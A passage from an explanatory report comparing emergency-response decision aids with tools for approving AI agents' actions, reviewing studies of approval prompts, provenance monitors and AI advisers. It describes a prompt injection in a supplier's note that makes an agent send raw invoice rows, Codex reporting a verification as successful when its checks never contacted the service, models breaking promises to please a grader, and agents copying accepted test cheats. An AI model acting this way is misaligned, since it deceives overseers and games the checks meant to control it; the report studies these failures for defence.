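- In the second group, an AI model had reviewed each action beforehand. It cleared 8 and escalated 10 to the participants.
- Participants in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

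| | Every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who wrote rules got the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people who used automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the randomisation, but the result was similar among people recruited before that change.

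The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without interfering with the task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That was reasonable enough, since they didn't know what would come up that day.

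It is less clear why they then approved so much. People who answered every prompt approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions, while those with rules approved 66.8% of the ones they saw. Selection explains some of this gap, because participants could have written rules to block the actions they firmly objected to. But it can't explain all of it, since about 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in the rules group, even with the automatically blocked ones included in the total. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risky cases, but we can't tell from Yan's experiment.

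The automated reviewer did better until people took over. It escalated all seven overreaching actions and three that the task required, but participants then approved 46.1% of the overreaching ones. If the software had refused everything it escalated, it would have blocked all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. The prompts used the same neutral descriptions as in the other groups, so participants didn't learn why the model had escalated an action. An obvious next step is to test prompts that give the reason.

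Plain-language rules also need software that can tell which actions they cover. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories from their descriptions, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The program missed 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. People also need to be able to change or revoke a permission later, but only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let them.

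### Tracking where a file came from

Some harmful actions look harmless in the approval prompt, however carefully the user reads it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has permitted the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains raw invoice rows, which the user had told the agent not to send.

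Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because someone can see it only by connecting the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending money to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. They address cumulative violations with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen with a monitoring program behind it.

The monitor records what the agent actually does and never relies on the agent's own description. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor also records the file's ancestry:

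*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Here *z*′ is the new file, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>*k*</sub> are its inputs, and *L* is the set of recorded sources behind each one. ∪ combines the sets, and ⊇ means "contains at least", so the new file's record includes every source behind every input. This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have used only a heading from one of the inputs, but it keeps sensitive sources in the record. The list of sources isn't enough to settle the invoice case, since a legitimate file of totals would also come from the raw invoices, so the monitor must also check how the agent derived the file.

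Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the action's combined effect and returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the record is complete and the effect would break the user's restrictions, and "allowed" otherwise. Keeping "unknown" separate prevents missing evidence from counting as evidence of safety or danger. When the monitor acts as an automatic gate, it blocks both violations and unknowns.

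The screen follows four design principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The original restriction appears first, in the user's exact words.
2. Bind the approval to the exact action. The screen names the tool, file and recipient from the monitor's record, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review.
3. Compose the consequence. One statement combines the pending action with the history that matters. In the invoice example it begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."
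4. Keep every claim checkable. The user can open the recorded events behind the statement, and gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

The screen shows the user that raw invoice rows are about to go to the auditor, but it doesn't display the verdict. The user has to compare this with "summary totals only". In the terms used for emergency systems, it is a passive tool, though the information it shows leaves little room for disagreement.

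### Testing the ledger on people

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four screens. Each volunteer decided on six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The first screen was a conventional prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third also showed the user's restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth, a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence.

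| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Replacing the plain prompt with the full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and organising the same facts into a ledger cut them by another 8.3. After adjustment, the estimated benefit of the ledger over the log was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the data are consistent with no added benefit. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister the study by publicly fixing their analysis in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory.

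Participants were also about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log. Their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger, although a display that helps people find errors faster can also give them false confidence. The ledger gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants with either screen approved 7 of those 30 requests, perhaps because a single sentence can't convey a route through several files.

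Half of the requests in the study were harmful, far more than in normal work. If the same error rates held when only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful, the ledger would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals and cause about 58 extra wrongful refusals compared with the plain prompt. Judging by the median times, it would also add nearly five hours of reading. Leaving the reading time aside, this is a good trade only if an unsafe approval is more than about 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. It would be worthwhile for the engineer who rated losing the team's branches as 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, but not for someone approving edits to a scratch file. The error rates would probably not hold, though, because people who rarely see a harmful request get used to saying yes.

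The human study also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless cases. Hossain and colleagues then used it as an automatic gate for two small AI models. Runs with an unauthorised action that went through fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

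The monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had a memory of earlier steps, but only 16 when it didn't. It also needs a fairly complete record. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record, blocking every "unknown" case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. They suggest sending these cases to a person instead, with a statement of what is missing. Kiro similarly sends doubtful cases to a person, but doesn't explain the source of the doubt.

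### What emergency advisers did that approval aids don't

IDA could forecast the state of the port after any action the manager asked about. The ledger's consequence statement is the nearest equivalent among approval aids, but it covers only the immediate effect of one proposed action, mostly where data would go. It wouldn't predict that a colleague would lose a week's work if a branch were deleted. RODOS could show how likely a dose was to exceed a threshold, whereas the ledger's "unknown" only marks a gap in the record.

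The most useful prediction for an overseer may be whether the action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts include the means of recovery and give stronger warnings for irreversible actions. Software already has some of the necessary information. Anthropic's classifier, for example, receives the current state of the files at risk before a command that could discard unsaved work. A person deciding whether to approve that command would benefit from seeing this information too.

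Sandboxes partly make up for the lack of forecasts. If an agent can touch only a copy of a project, nobody needs to predict exactly what its commands will do, because any damage is limited to the copy. A port manager choosing a firefighting plan has no such option. However, sandboxes help least with the decisions that reach the overseer, because the actions that still need approval are mostly the ones that affect things outside the sandbox.

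Suggesting alternatives is the function that approval aids most clearly lack. IDA proposed a plan and could produce another if an action failed. Coding agents also find alternatives, but typically after a refusal, and the agent chooses which one to try. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests until the agent stopped asking and tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. If the approval prompt showed the agent's next-best option, people could see what the agent would be likely to do if they refused.

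Claude Code's command prompt sometimes offers a third answer, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which lets the user avoid being asked again but doesn't improve the action. Approval of whole plans is better for improving actions because the user can edit the plan or tell the agent what to change. Yan suggests another option for reversible actions, a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with the chance to undo the action afterwards.

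Tools for recording decisions exist, but users can't count on having them. OpenAI lets organisations log each approval or refusal in Codex, its source (the user or a setting), and part of the action's output, but this logging is off by default. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of what agents had done. Even a complete list of commands and clicks would not show why the overseer agreed or whether the decision turned out well. IDA's manager entered what had happened after each order, and the next plan started from that updated situation.

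Those missing details matter for some proposed permission systems, which learn from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A system that learned from the clicks of Anthropic's 1,053 testers would treat dangerous commands as wanted about 86% of the time.

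## Missing and misleading evidence

RODOS needs a source term, and the consent ledger needs a record of what the agent did, but either input may be missing. Emergency managers have often had to decide without a crucial input. The best-documented case involves SPEEDI, Japan's radiation forecasting system, in the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

### A forecast with one number missing

SPEEDI's designers expected it to receive the source term from a second system, which collected readings from the reactors. After the earthquake on 11 March, the readings never arrived. *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, part of the final report by the government's Investigation Committee, traces the failure to a relay device at the plant. The device stood in a building without an emergency generator and had no backup battery. The cable had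 been too short when the plant's owner, TEPCO, installed the device four months earlier, and TEPCO hadn't returned to finish the job. A longer cable wouldn't have helped much, because the battery could have run down in about two hours and the government's own data line failed the same afternoon.

The operators therefore gave SPEEDI a "unit release" of one becquerel per hour, much as the Swiss regulator does with JRODOS, and ran it every hour from 16:00 that day. A little algebra shows what such a run is good for. The dose at a place *x* is

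*D*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *q*<sub>*h*</sub> *c*<sub>*h*</sub>(*x*).

*q*<sub>*h*</sub> is the amount released in hour *h*, and *c*<sub>*h*</sub>(*x*) is the dose that each becquerel released in that hour would cause at *x*. SPEEDI could estimate *c*<sub>*h*</sub>(*x*) from the weather and terrain, but not *q*<sub>*h*</sub>.

Suppose that nearly the whole release happens in a single hour, and that the dose per becquerel is four times as high on the northern road out of a town as on the southern one. The southern road is then better however large the release is, because *q* multiplies both doses. But whether the town needs to leave at all depends on whether *q* times *c* exceeds some threshold. One good measurement could settle that, because dividing the reading at a monitoring post by SPEEDI's value for that post gives *q*, which then gives the dose everywhere else. But the tsunami and the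 power cuts had knocked out 23 of Fukushima Prefecture's 24 monitoring posts, according to *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, a chapter of the committee's interim report.

Even the direction the material travels is uncertain if nobody knows when it was released. On 12 March the hourly runs showed material moving out to sea until noon, then south, then west, and by late afternoon north-west and north. Material released at 11 a.m. would have gone in nearly the opposite direction from material released at 4:30 p.m.

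### Three forecasts and the plumes that followed

The nuclear regulator's emergency centre also asked for forecasts of specific events. Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* compares these forecasts with readings that nobody could see at the time, which Fukushima Prefecture published in September 2012.

| Event | Forecast received | What it showed | What instruments recorded |
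|---|---|---|---|
| Venting of Unit 1, 12 March, with the main release from about 14:30 | By 13:42 | A plume towards Kamihatori, 5.6 km north-west, perhaps slightly too far south | 1,590 µSv/h at Kamihatori at 15:00 |
| Hydrogen explosion at Unit 1, 12 March, 15:36 | By 16:49 | A plume towards Namie and Minamisoma | Rising doses towards Namie at 17:00 and towards Minamisoma between 19:00 and 20:00 |
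| Suspected damage to Unit 2, 15 March, about 6:00 | 6:51 | Iodine settling to the north-west over the 24 hours from 9:00 | Rising doses west and north-west of the plant from the afternoon, with 1,020 µSv/h at Yamada, 4.1 km away, at midnight |

A microsievert (µSv) is a thousandth of a millisievert. If the rate at Kamihatori had persisted, someone outdoors would have reached 100 millisieverts, the former German threshold for evacuation, in under three days. The rate had fallen to 30 µSv/h by 15 March.

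The hourly runs were less accurate than these special ones. Their predicted plumes were often one to three hours behind the real ones, and the runs failed in the nearly calm air of the mornings of 12 and 13 March. Timing errors matter less in a map of the total dose over 24 hours, because a plume that arrives two hours late still adds about the same amount. One such map, which reached the local emergency centre at 2:32 on 15 March, showed doses rising to the south in the morning and to the north-west in the evening. The education ministry did use forecasts of this kind to send a monitoring team north-west.

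Chino's review deserves some caution. Chino worked at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the body behind SPEEDI. The review looks mainly at periods when doses on land rose sharply, which makes it better for finding hits than for counting false alarms. It also compares maps with readings by eye instead of scoring them. Still, the forecasts' arrival times and the readings are on record. In the talk *What Happened from the Accidental Release of Radioactive Materials*, Iwasaki, a meteorologist at Tohoku University, also favours using such forecasts for evacuation, but warns about rain. Rain washes material out of the air and creates hot spots far from the plant, and forecasts of where it will fall can be badly wrong.

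### What the forecasts could have changed

The government ordered evacuation within 3 km of the plant on the evening of 11 March, within 10 km early the next morning and within 20 km that evening. At 11:00 on 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors. Several organisations had the hourly forecasts, but none used the maps to discuss evacuation, because the forecasts assumed a made-up release and so couldn't show real doses.

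Towns had to choose their own routes. On 15 March, Namie moved its residents to the city of Nihonmatsu, and many people from Minamisoma went to Iitate and Kawamata. According to the committee's final report, those who left at around 15:00 probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. The hourly runs from 13:00 onwards had shown the plume heading west to north-west. By mid-April, officials had almost agreed to publish the unit-release runs but withhold those based on other assumed inputs, because they thought those runs would confuse people. The chief cabinet secretary ordered the release of everything on 25 April, and the agencies had put it all online by 3 May.

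The inquiries disagreed about how much this mattered. The government's committee said SPEEDI should have played a part in the evacuation. It argued in its interim report that towns, which knew their own roads, could probably have used the unit-release forecasts to choose better routes. Chino reports that the parliamentary commission, NAIIC, thought the forecasts had limited usefulness for evacuation decisions and wanted stronger radiation monitoring instead. But in its summary, the commission criticises the education ministry for failing to use the systems it had prepared.

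These views conflict less than they seem to. The size of an evacuation zone depends on *q*, and the committee concedes that the zones would presumably have been the same if someone had brought up SPEEDI. The choice between two roads doesn't depend on *q* if people know roughly when the release is happening. On 15 March they did, because instruments at the plant's main gate recorded very high radiation that morning. So the commission's doubts are reasonable about distances, but the committee has the better argument about routes, at least for that day.

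The new nuclear regulator chose to rely on measurements over forecasts. *SPEEDI radiation forecasting dropped by NRA as primary alert system*, Kawada's 2014 report in the Asahi Shimbun, describes guidelines under which everyone within 5 km leaves immediately after a severe accident. People within 30 km stay indoors, and whether they leave depends on measured radiation. The guidelines reduce SPEEDI's output to "reference information". Measurements have the advantage of needing no source term, but they give no warning before the plume arrives and require monitoring posts that survive the disaster. Chino prefers to combine forecasts and measurements by fitting a unit-release map to whatever readings are available.

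### Several scenarios instead of one

Advisers can leave the unknown quantity out by using a unit release, or they can fill it in several ways and show the decision-makers all the results. French, Argyris and colleagues (2017) tried the second approach in *Uncertainty Handling during Nuclear Accidents*, with people who might advise the British government in a real emergency.

In a first workshop, which followed existing practice, the advisers concentrated on a "reasonable worst case", a bad outcome likely enough to plan for. French and colleagues object that planners devised this idea to decide how many resources to set aside before an emergency. A single worst case can hide other kinds of harm, and it doesn't show how different responses would change the outcome.

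A later workshop with similar participants used an imaginary accident in which a small early release might be followed by a much larger one. A change in the wind could carry the plume out to sea, so timing was very important. The researchers showed maps of four scenarios with different releases and weather. The maps broadened the discussion, but the participants soon picked one scenario as their worst case and concentrated on it. They considered immediate health effects and ignored agriculture.

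The participants, who were experts, also mistook a conditional probability for an overall one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second release has a 20% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30% chance of being very large. The overall chance of a very large second release is then 6%, so a group that takes the 30% as the overall chance will think the danger is five times as great as it is.

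French and colleagues think they presented the scenarios too separately, and suggest putting the impacts side by side in a table. They would also ask the group to draft points for a press release, since working out what to tell the public has widened discussion in earlier work. Both ideas seem sensible, but they have yet to test them in this setting. The two workshops show that displaying uncertainty is not enough to make people use it, but two are too few to show that scenarios improve decisions.

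Many of the gaps in an emergency are practical, like TEPCO's short cable, and have nothing to do with physics. *Knowing the unknowns*, a study of 11 radiological emergency exercises in 2017 and 2018, found that most of the uncertainties concerned practical matters, such as communication tools that might fail or plans that didn't fit the situation.

### Gaps that nobody has marked

The lesson of SPEEDI seems to be that people should see partial evidence, with a clear statement of what is missing. SPEEDI's operators could easily have done this because they knew which number they lacked. With an approval aid, it is often harder to identify what is missing. The gap may be the purpose behind a command, such as what the agent took "old branches" to mean, or a fact that the agent left out of its report without anyone noticing.

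*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an omission. The researchers asked Codex to speed up an experiment pipeline and then verify it, which included checking a live connection to an outside service. All four checks passed and Codex reported that the verification had succeeded, but the checks had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. The researchers ran the task again with software that made Codex review the evidence before reporting. This time Codex found the stored response and wrote that the live connection remained unverified, which is equivalent to printing "direction only, dose unknown" on a SPEEDI map.

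In another of their tasks, the plan left a gap by asking for the best setting of a classifier but listing two measures of success without ranking them. One setting was right in 70% of cases and found every positive case, while the other was right in 80% but found only a third of the positives. Without the review software, Codex picked the second setting and explained its assumption at the end. With the software, it asked the user first. Sun and colleagues report five such comparisons, all based on known problems, each with one run with the software and one without. The comparisons illustrate what a marked gap looks like but don't measure how often software can find one.

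The researchers collected 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. They cut each record off before the objection and asked AI models to find the decision that most needed the user's attention. Given the raw record, eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. The researchers then used a program to group each request with the actions and responses that followed it. All eight models improved, and the range rose to 37% to 61%. Long records were harder. For three of the models, the average on raw records fell from 67% in the shortest third of the sessions to 42% in the longest third.

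False alarms are also a problem. In a separate test, half the sessions contained a decision worth raising and half didn't. With the grouped evidence, GLM-5.3 raised an alert in 54% of the sessions that needed one and 16% of those that didn't. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 94% and 84%. If one session in ten contained such a decision, an alert from GLM-5.3 would raise the probability that a session contains one from 10% to about 27%, while an alert from Luna would raise it only to about 11%. An overseer would therefore learn almost nothing from Luna's alerts, even though Luna misses very few of these decisions.

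The failures make the SPEEDI lesson hard to apply directly. In the sessions with real users, three models failed to identify or fully disclose between 55 and 59 of the 100 decisions, by one AI judge's count (another judge counted 65 or 66). In every one of those failures, the model already had the relevant evidence. A notice saying "part of the record is missing" would have been false, and it wouldn't have helped the models recognize why the evidence mattered.

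Part of the lesson still applies, because an aid can report facts that hold whatever the agent is trying to do, just as SPEEDI could compare two roads without knowing the size of the release. For example, whether the team can restore a deleted branch doesn't depend on why the agent wants to delete it. If every branch is recoverable, the engineer can reasonably approve the command even while its purpose is unclear. If three of them aren't, the aid can name those three and ask whether "old" was meant to include them. A question like this lets the user fill a gap in the record that the ledger's "unknown" verdict only marks.

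### When the agent writes the report

Much of what an overseer reads comes from the AI agent whose action is under review, so it may be shaped by what the overseer hopes to find. Smoke and radiation can be hard for an emergency manager to interpret, but they don't depend on the manager's hopes.

By Bayes' theorem, a reassuring report is useful only to the extent that the agent is more likely to write it when the action is safe than when it isn't. If the agent would write the same report either way, reading it should not change how worried the overseer is.

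This can happen without dishonesty. Codex's report on the four checks was misleading because Codex hadn't looked at where the response came from. But training may also give models a tendency to produce whatever earns approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader, so reward-seeking also includes acting on beliefs about what a monitor will approve.

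Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do the job behave identically when the grader rewards a good job. To separate the two aims, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

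A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment shows that ordinary training for capability can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. However, it measured broken promises, not misleading reports to someone approving an action. None of these versions had gone through safety training, so the numbers don't describe a model that people use.

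As a precaution, a tool can take facts about actions, files and recipients from a record that the agent can't write, as the ledger's monitor does, but such a record doesn't show the agent's purpose. When SPEEDI lacked a source term, a monitoring post could in principle have supplied one, whereas no comparable instrument measures what an agent is trying to achieve. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, which helps, but Højmark and colleagues note that the reasoning often doesn't clearly match the final action. An overseer can therefore treat it only as a clue to the agent's purpose.

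Other people can also put misleading material into the evidence, which a meteorologist checking SPEEDI's wind data did not have to worry about. In the invoice case, hidden instructions in a supplier's note misled the agent. An AI adviser that reads the same note for context is exposed to the same instructions.

### How much a second model adds

If an agent's own account is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask another model. Some designers go further and ask several, on the theory that three models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how much their agreement is worth. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as

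*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0, each judge counts in full. With a correlation of 1, all of them together count as one.

The researchers asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with reference labels. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two styles of prompt each, had errors with an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had an error correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4. Across all the leading models in the study, those from different companies shared about as many errors as different versions of Google's Gemini did.

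The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93% of the time. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly worse than the judges' average of 71%.

Some of the correlation may come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, all the good judges will disagree with it together and appear to share an error. For judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, a small number of bad labels would be enough to matter. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they did this for the ten weaker judges, which made far more errors of their own. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different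 kind of AI judge. It lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause, alongside overly literal reading and shared training, but its data couldn't separate them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model checks another's work, which is closer to approving an agent's action than choosing between two answers is. Each judge tended to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially models from the judge's own family. In the branch case, an adviser that, like the agent, read "old branches" as including the ones on the server would find nothing wrong with the command.

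An invented example gives a sense of scale. Let the agent propose a wrong action with probability *a*, and let the adviser misjudge an action with probability *b*. The probability that both go wrong together is

*ab* + ρ √(*a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*)).

If both probabilities are 10% and the errors are independent, 1% of all actions are wrong and get past the adviser. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, as they did for the three leading judges, about 6% do. A designer could instead choose a small open model as the adviser. Hossain and colleagues found that such models were wrong 34% of the time, but that their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. With those figures, about 4.4% of actions are wrong and get through, rather than 6%. But the small model also wrongly objects to about 30% of all actions, compared with 4% for the strong one, and few overseers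 would tolerate that for long.

People may be more independent advisers than any model. In Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. Given how many dangerous commands they refused overall, they should have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the software's. Some commands evidently looked harmless to both, but a rough estimate of the correlation between their errors is only about 0.09, far below that of the leading AI judges. The testers' main weakness was that they caught few dangerous commands of any kind.

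### Approvals that other agents can see

Besides sharing errors through shared training, agents that work in a team can also spread them by reading one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass it was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

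Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the team's shared record. When a note in the record added that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most of the agents still cheated after the correction.

An unsafe approval may therefore do more harm than the approved action itself. If other agents can see the approval, it becomes part of their evidence about what people allow. The harm *U* in the overseer's rule for refusing should then include harm from later actions that the approval makes more likely. Emergency managers don't face this problem with fires, because a fire can't learn from a manager's earlier orders.

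Refusal has limits too, because it can block a bad action and still leave it on record for others to find. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the submitted code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is a good result for AI advisers, because it shows that a model can recognise a bad action even while the models it reviews are copying one another. But of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat themselves.

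Telling agents honestly about the fault worked better than a bare refusal. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That fell to 12 with one warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 with two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was recorded as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. A note acknowledging that the test was faulty also helped, cutting the rate of copying an accepted cheat from 86% to 44% in one OpenAI model, but only from 95% to 81% in another. Marking a known defect in the evidence, which nobody did for the towns around Fukushima, therefore seems to help agents as well as people.

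All of these results come from programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An overseer should give one such report more weight than passing results from a whole team, because the overseer can check the reported fault, while the passing results may all be copies of a single mistake.

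## Whether people act on good advice

People may ignore an approval aid even when it has complete evidence and a reliable adviser. They may also follow it when it is wrong. Research on these problems began in aviation and healthcare, and two randomised trials have since tested AI advice with emergency dispatchers.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, describes people using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. The opposite problem is under-reliance, in which people ignore sound advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that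 false alarms often cause it.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on drug prescriptions, correct advice from the software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. If the two sorts of case were otherwise alike, the software would have to be right more than about 60% of the time to do more good than harm. People may fail to use good advice more often than they follow bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered questions together with an AI missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it, and it misled them on 1.7%.

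With AI agents, a person can make both mistakes in a single approval. If the agent proposes to delete the branches, a second model warns against it, and the engineer approves anyway, the engineer has relied too little on the second model and too much on the agent. A dispatcher who ignores an alert still uses their own judgement of the call, but an overseer who ignores a warning may be relying on the agent's judgement instead.

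### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, chest compressions from a bystander can improve their chances. Whether a bystander gives them often depends on the emergency dispatcher recognising the cardiac arrest over the phone. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When it passed a threshold, the software could put a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

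Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomised 5,242 calls that the software had flagged. Dispatchers saw the alert for about half the calls, and for the rest the software recorded it without showing it to them. The main analysis covers the 654 calls in which a national registry confirmed a cardiac arrest and no other reason for exclusion applied.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
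|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. If those who saw alerts had heeded every one, they would have recognised 22 more arrests and missed none, because the trial included only calls that the software had flagged.

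The trial had less chance of finding a benefit than its size suggests. The researchers designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so they could improve by 9.5 points at most. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have had no effect or may have prevented a good share of the misses.

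Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all cardiac arrests in the period, a lower share than on the calls that triggered alerts, while the software flagged 85.0%. The alerts therefore tended to come on calls where the dispatcher would have recognised the arrest anyway.

This early result comes from software that predates today's language models. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two of the trial's researchers, suggests that dispatchers lacked trust in the software. Most alerts were false, and the software gave no confidence level and did not show which part of the conversation had triggered an alert. Blomberg and his co-authors also say that, in hindsight, they should have trained the dispatchers more.

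### Ambulance priorities in Sweden

A newer trial, MADLAD, had a more encouraging result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied cases at two Swedish dispatch centres in which one ambulance came free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it wasn't. In the other half, it calculated the scores but hid them.

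The primary outcome was whether the ambulance went first to the sickest patient, judged by the vital signs the crew measured on arrival. This happened in 68.3% of 660 cases with visible scores and 62.5% of 585 cases without (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time because ties counted as correct. Dispatchers beat chance by 12.6 percentage points with visible scores, nearly double the 6.8 points without them.

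Dispatchers used the advice. They sent the ambulance first to the top-scored patient in 80.9% of cases when they could see the scores, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't. Following the scores every time would have raised the share of correct choices by 3.9 percentage points, to 72.2%. That gain would have come entirely from the 19.1% of cases in which dispatchers departed from the advice. In those cases, the top-scored patient would have been the right choice about 20 percentage points more often than the patient they picked.

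The colours made no clear difference. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of the confident recommendations and 80.3% of the others, although the confident ones were right 78.5% of the time and the others only 67.4%.

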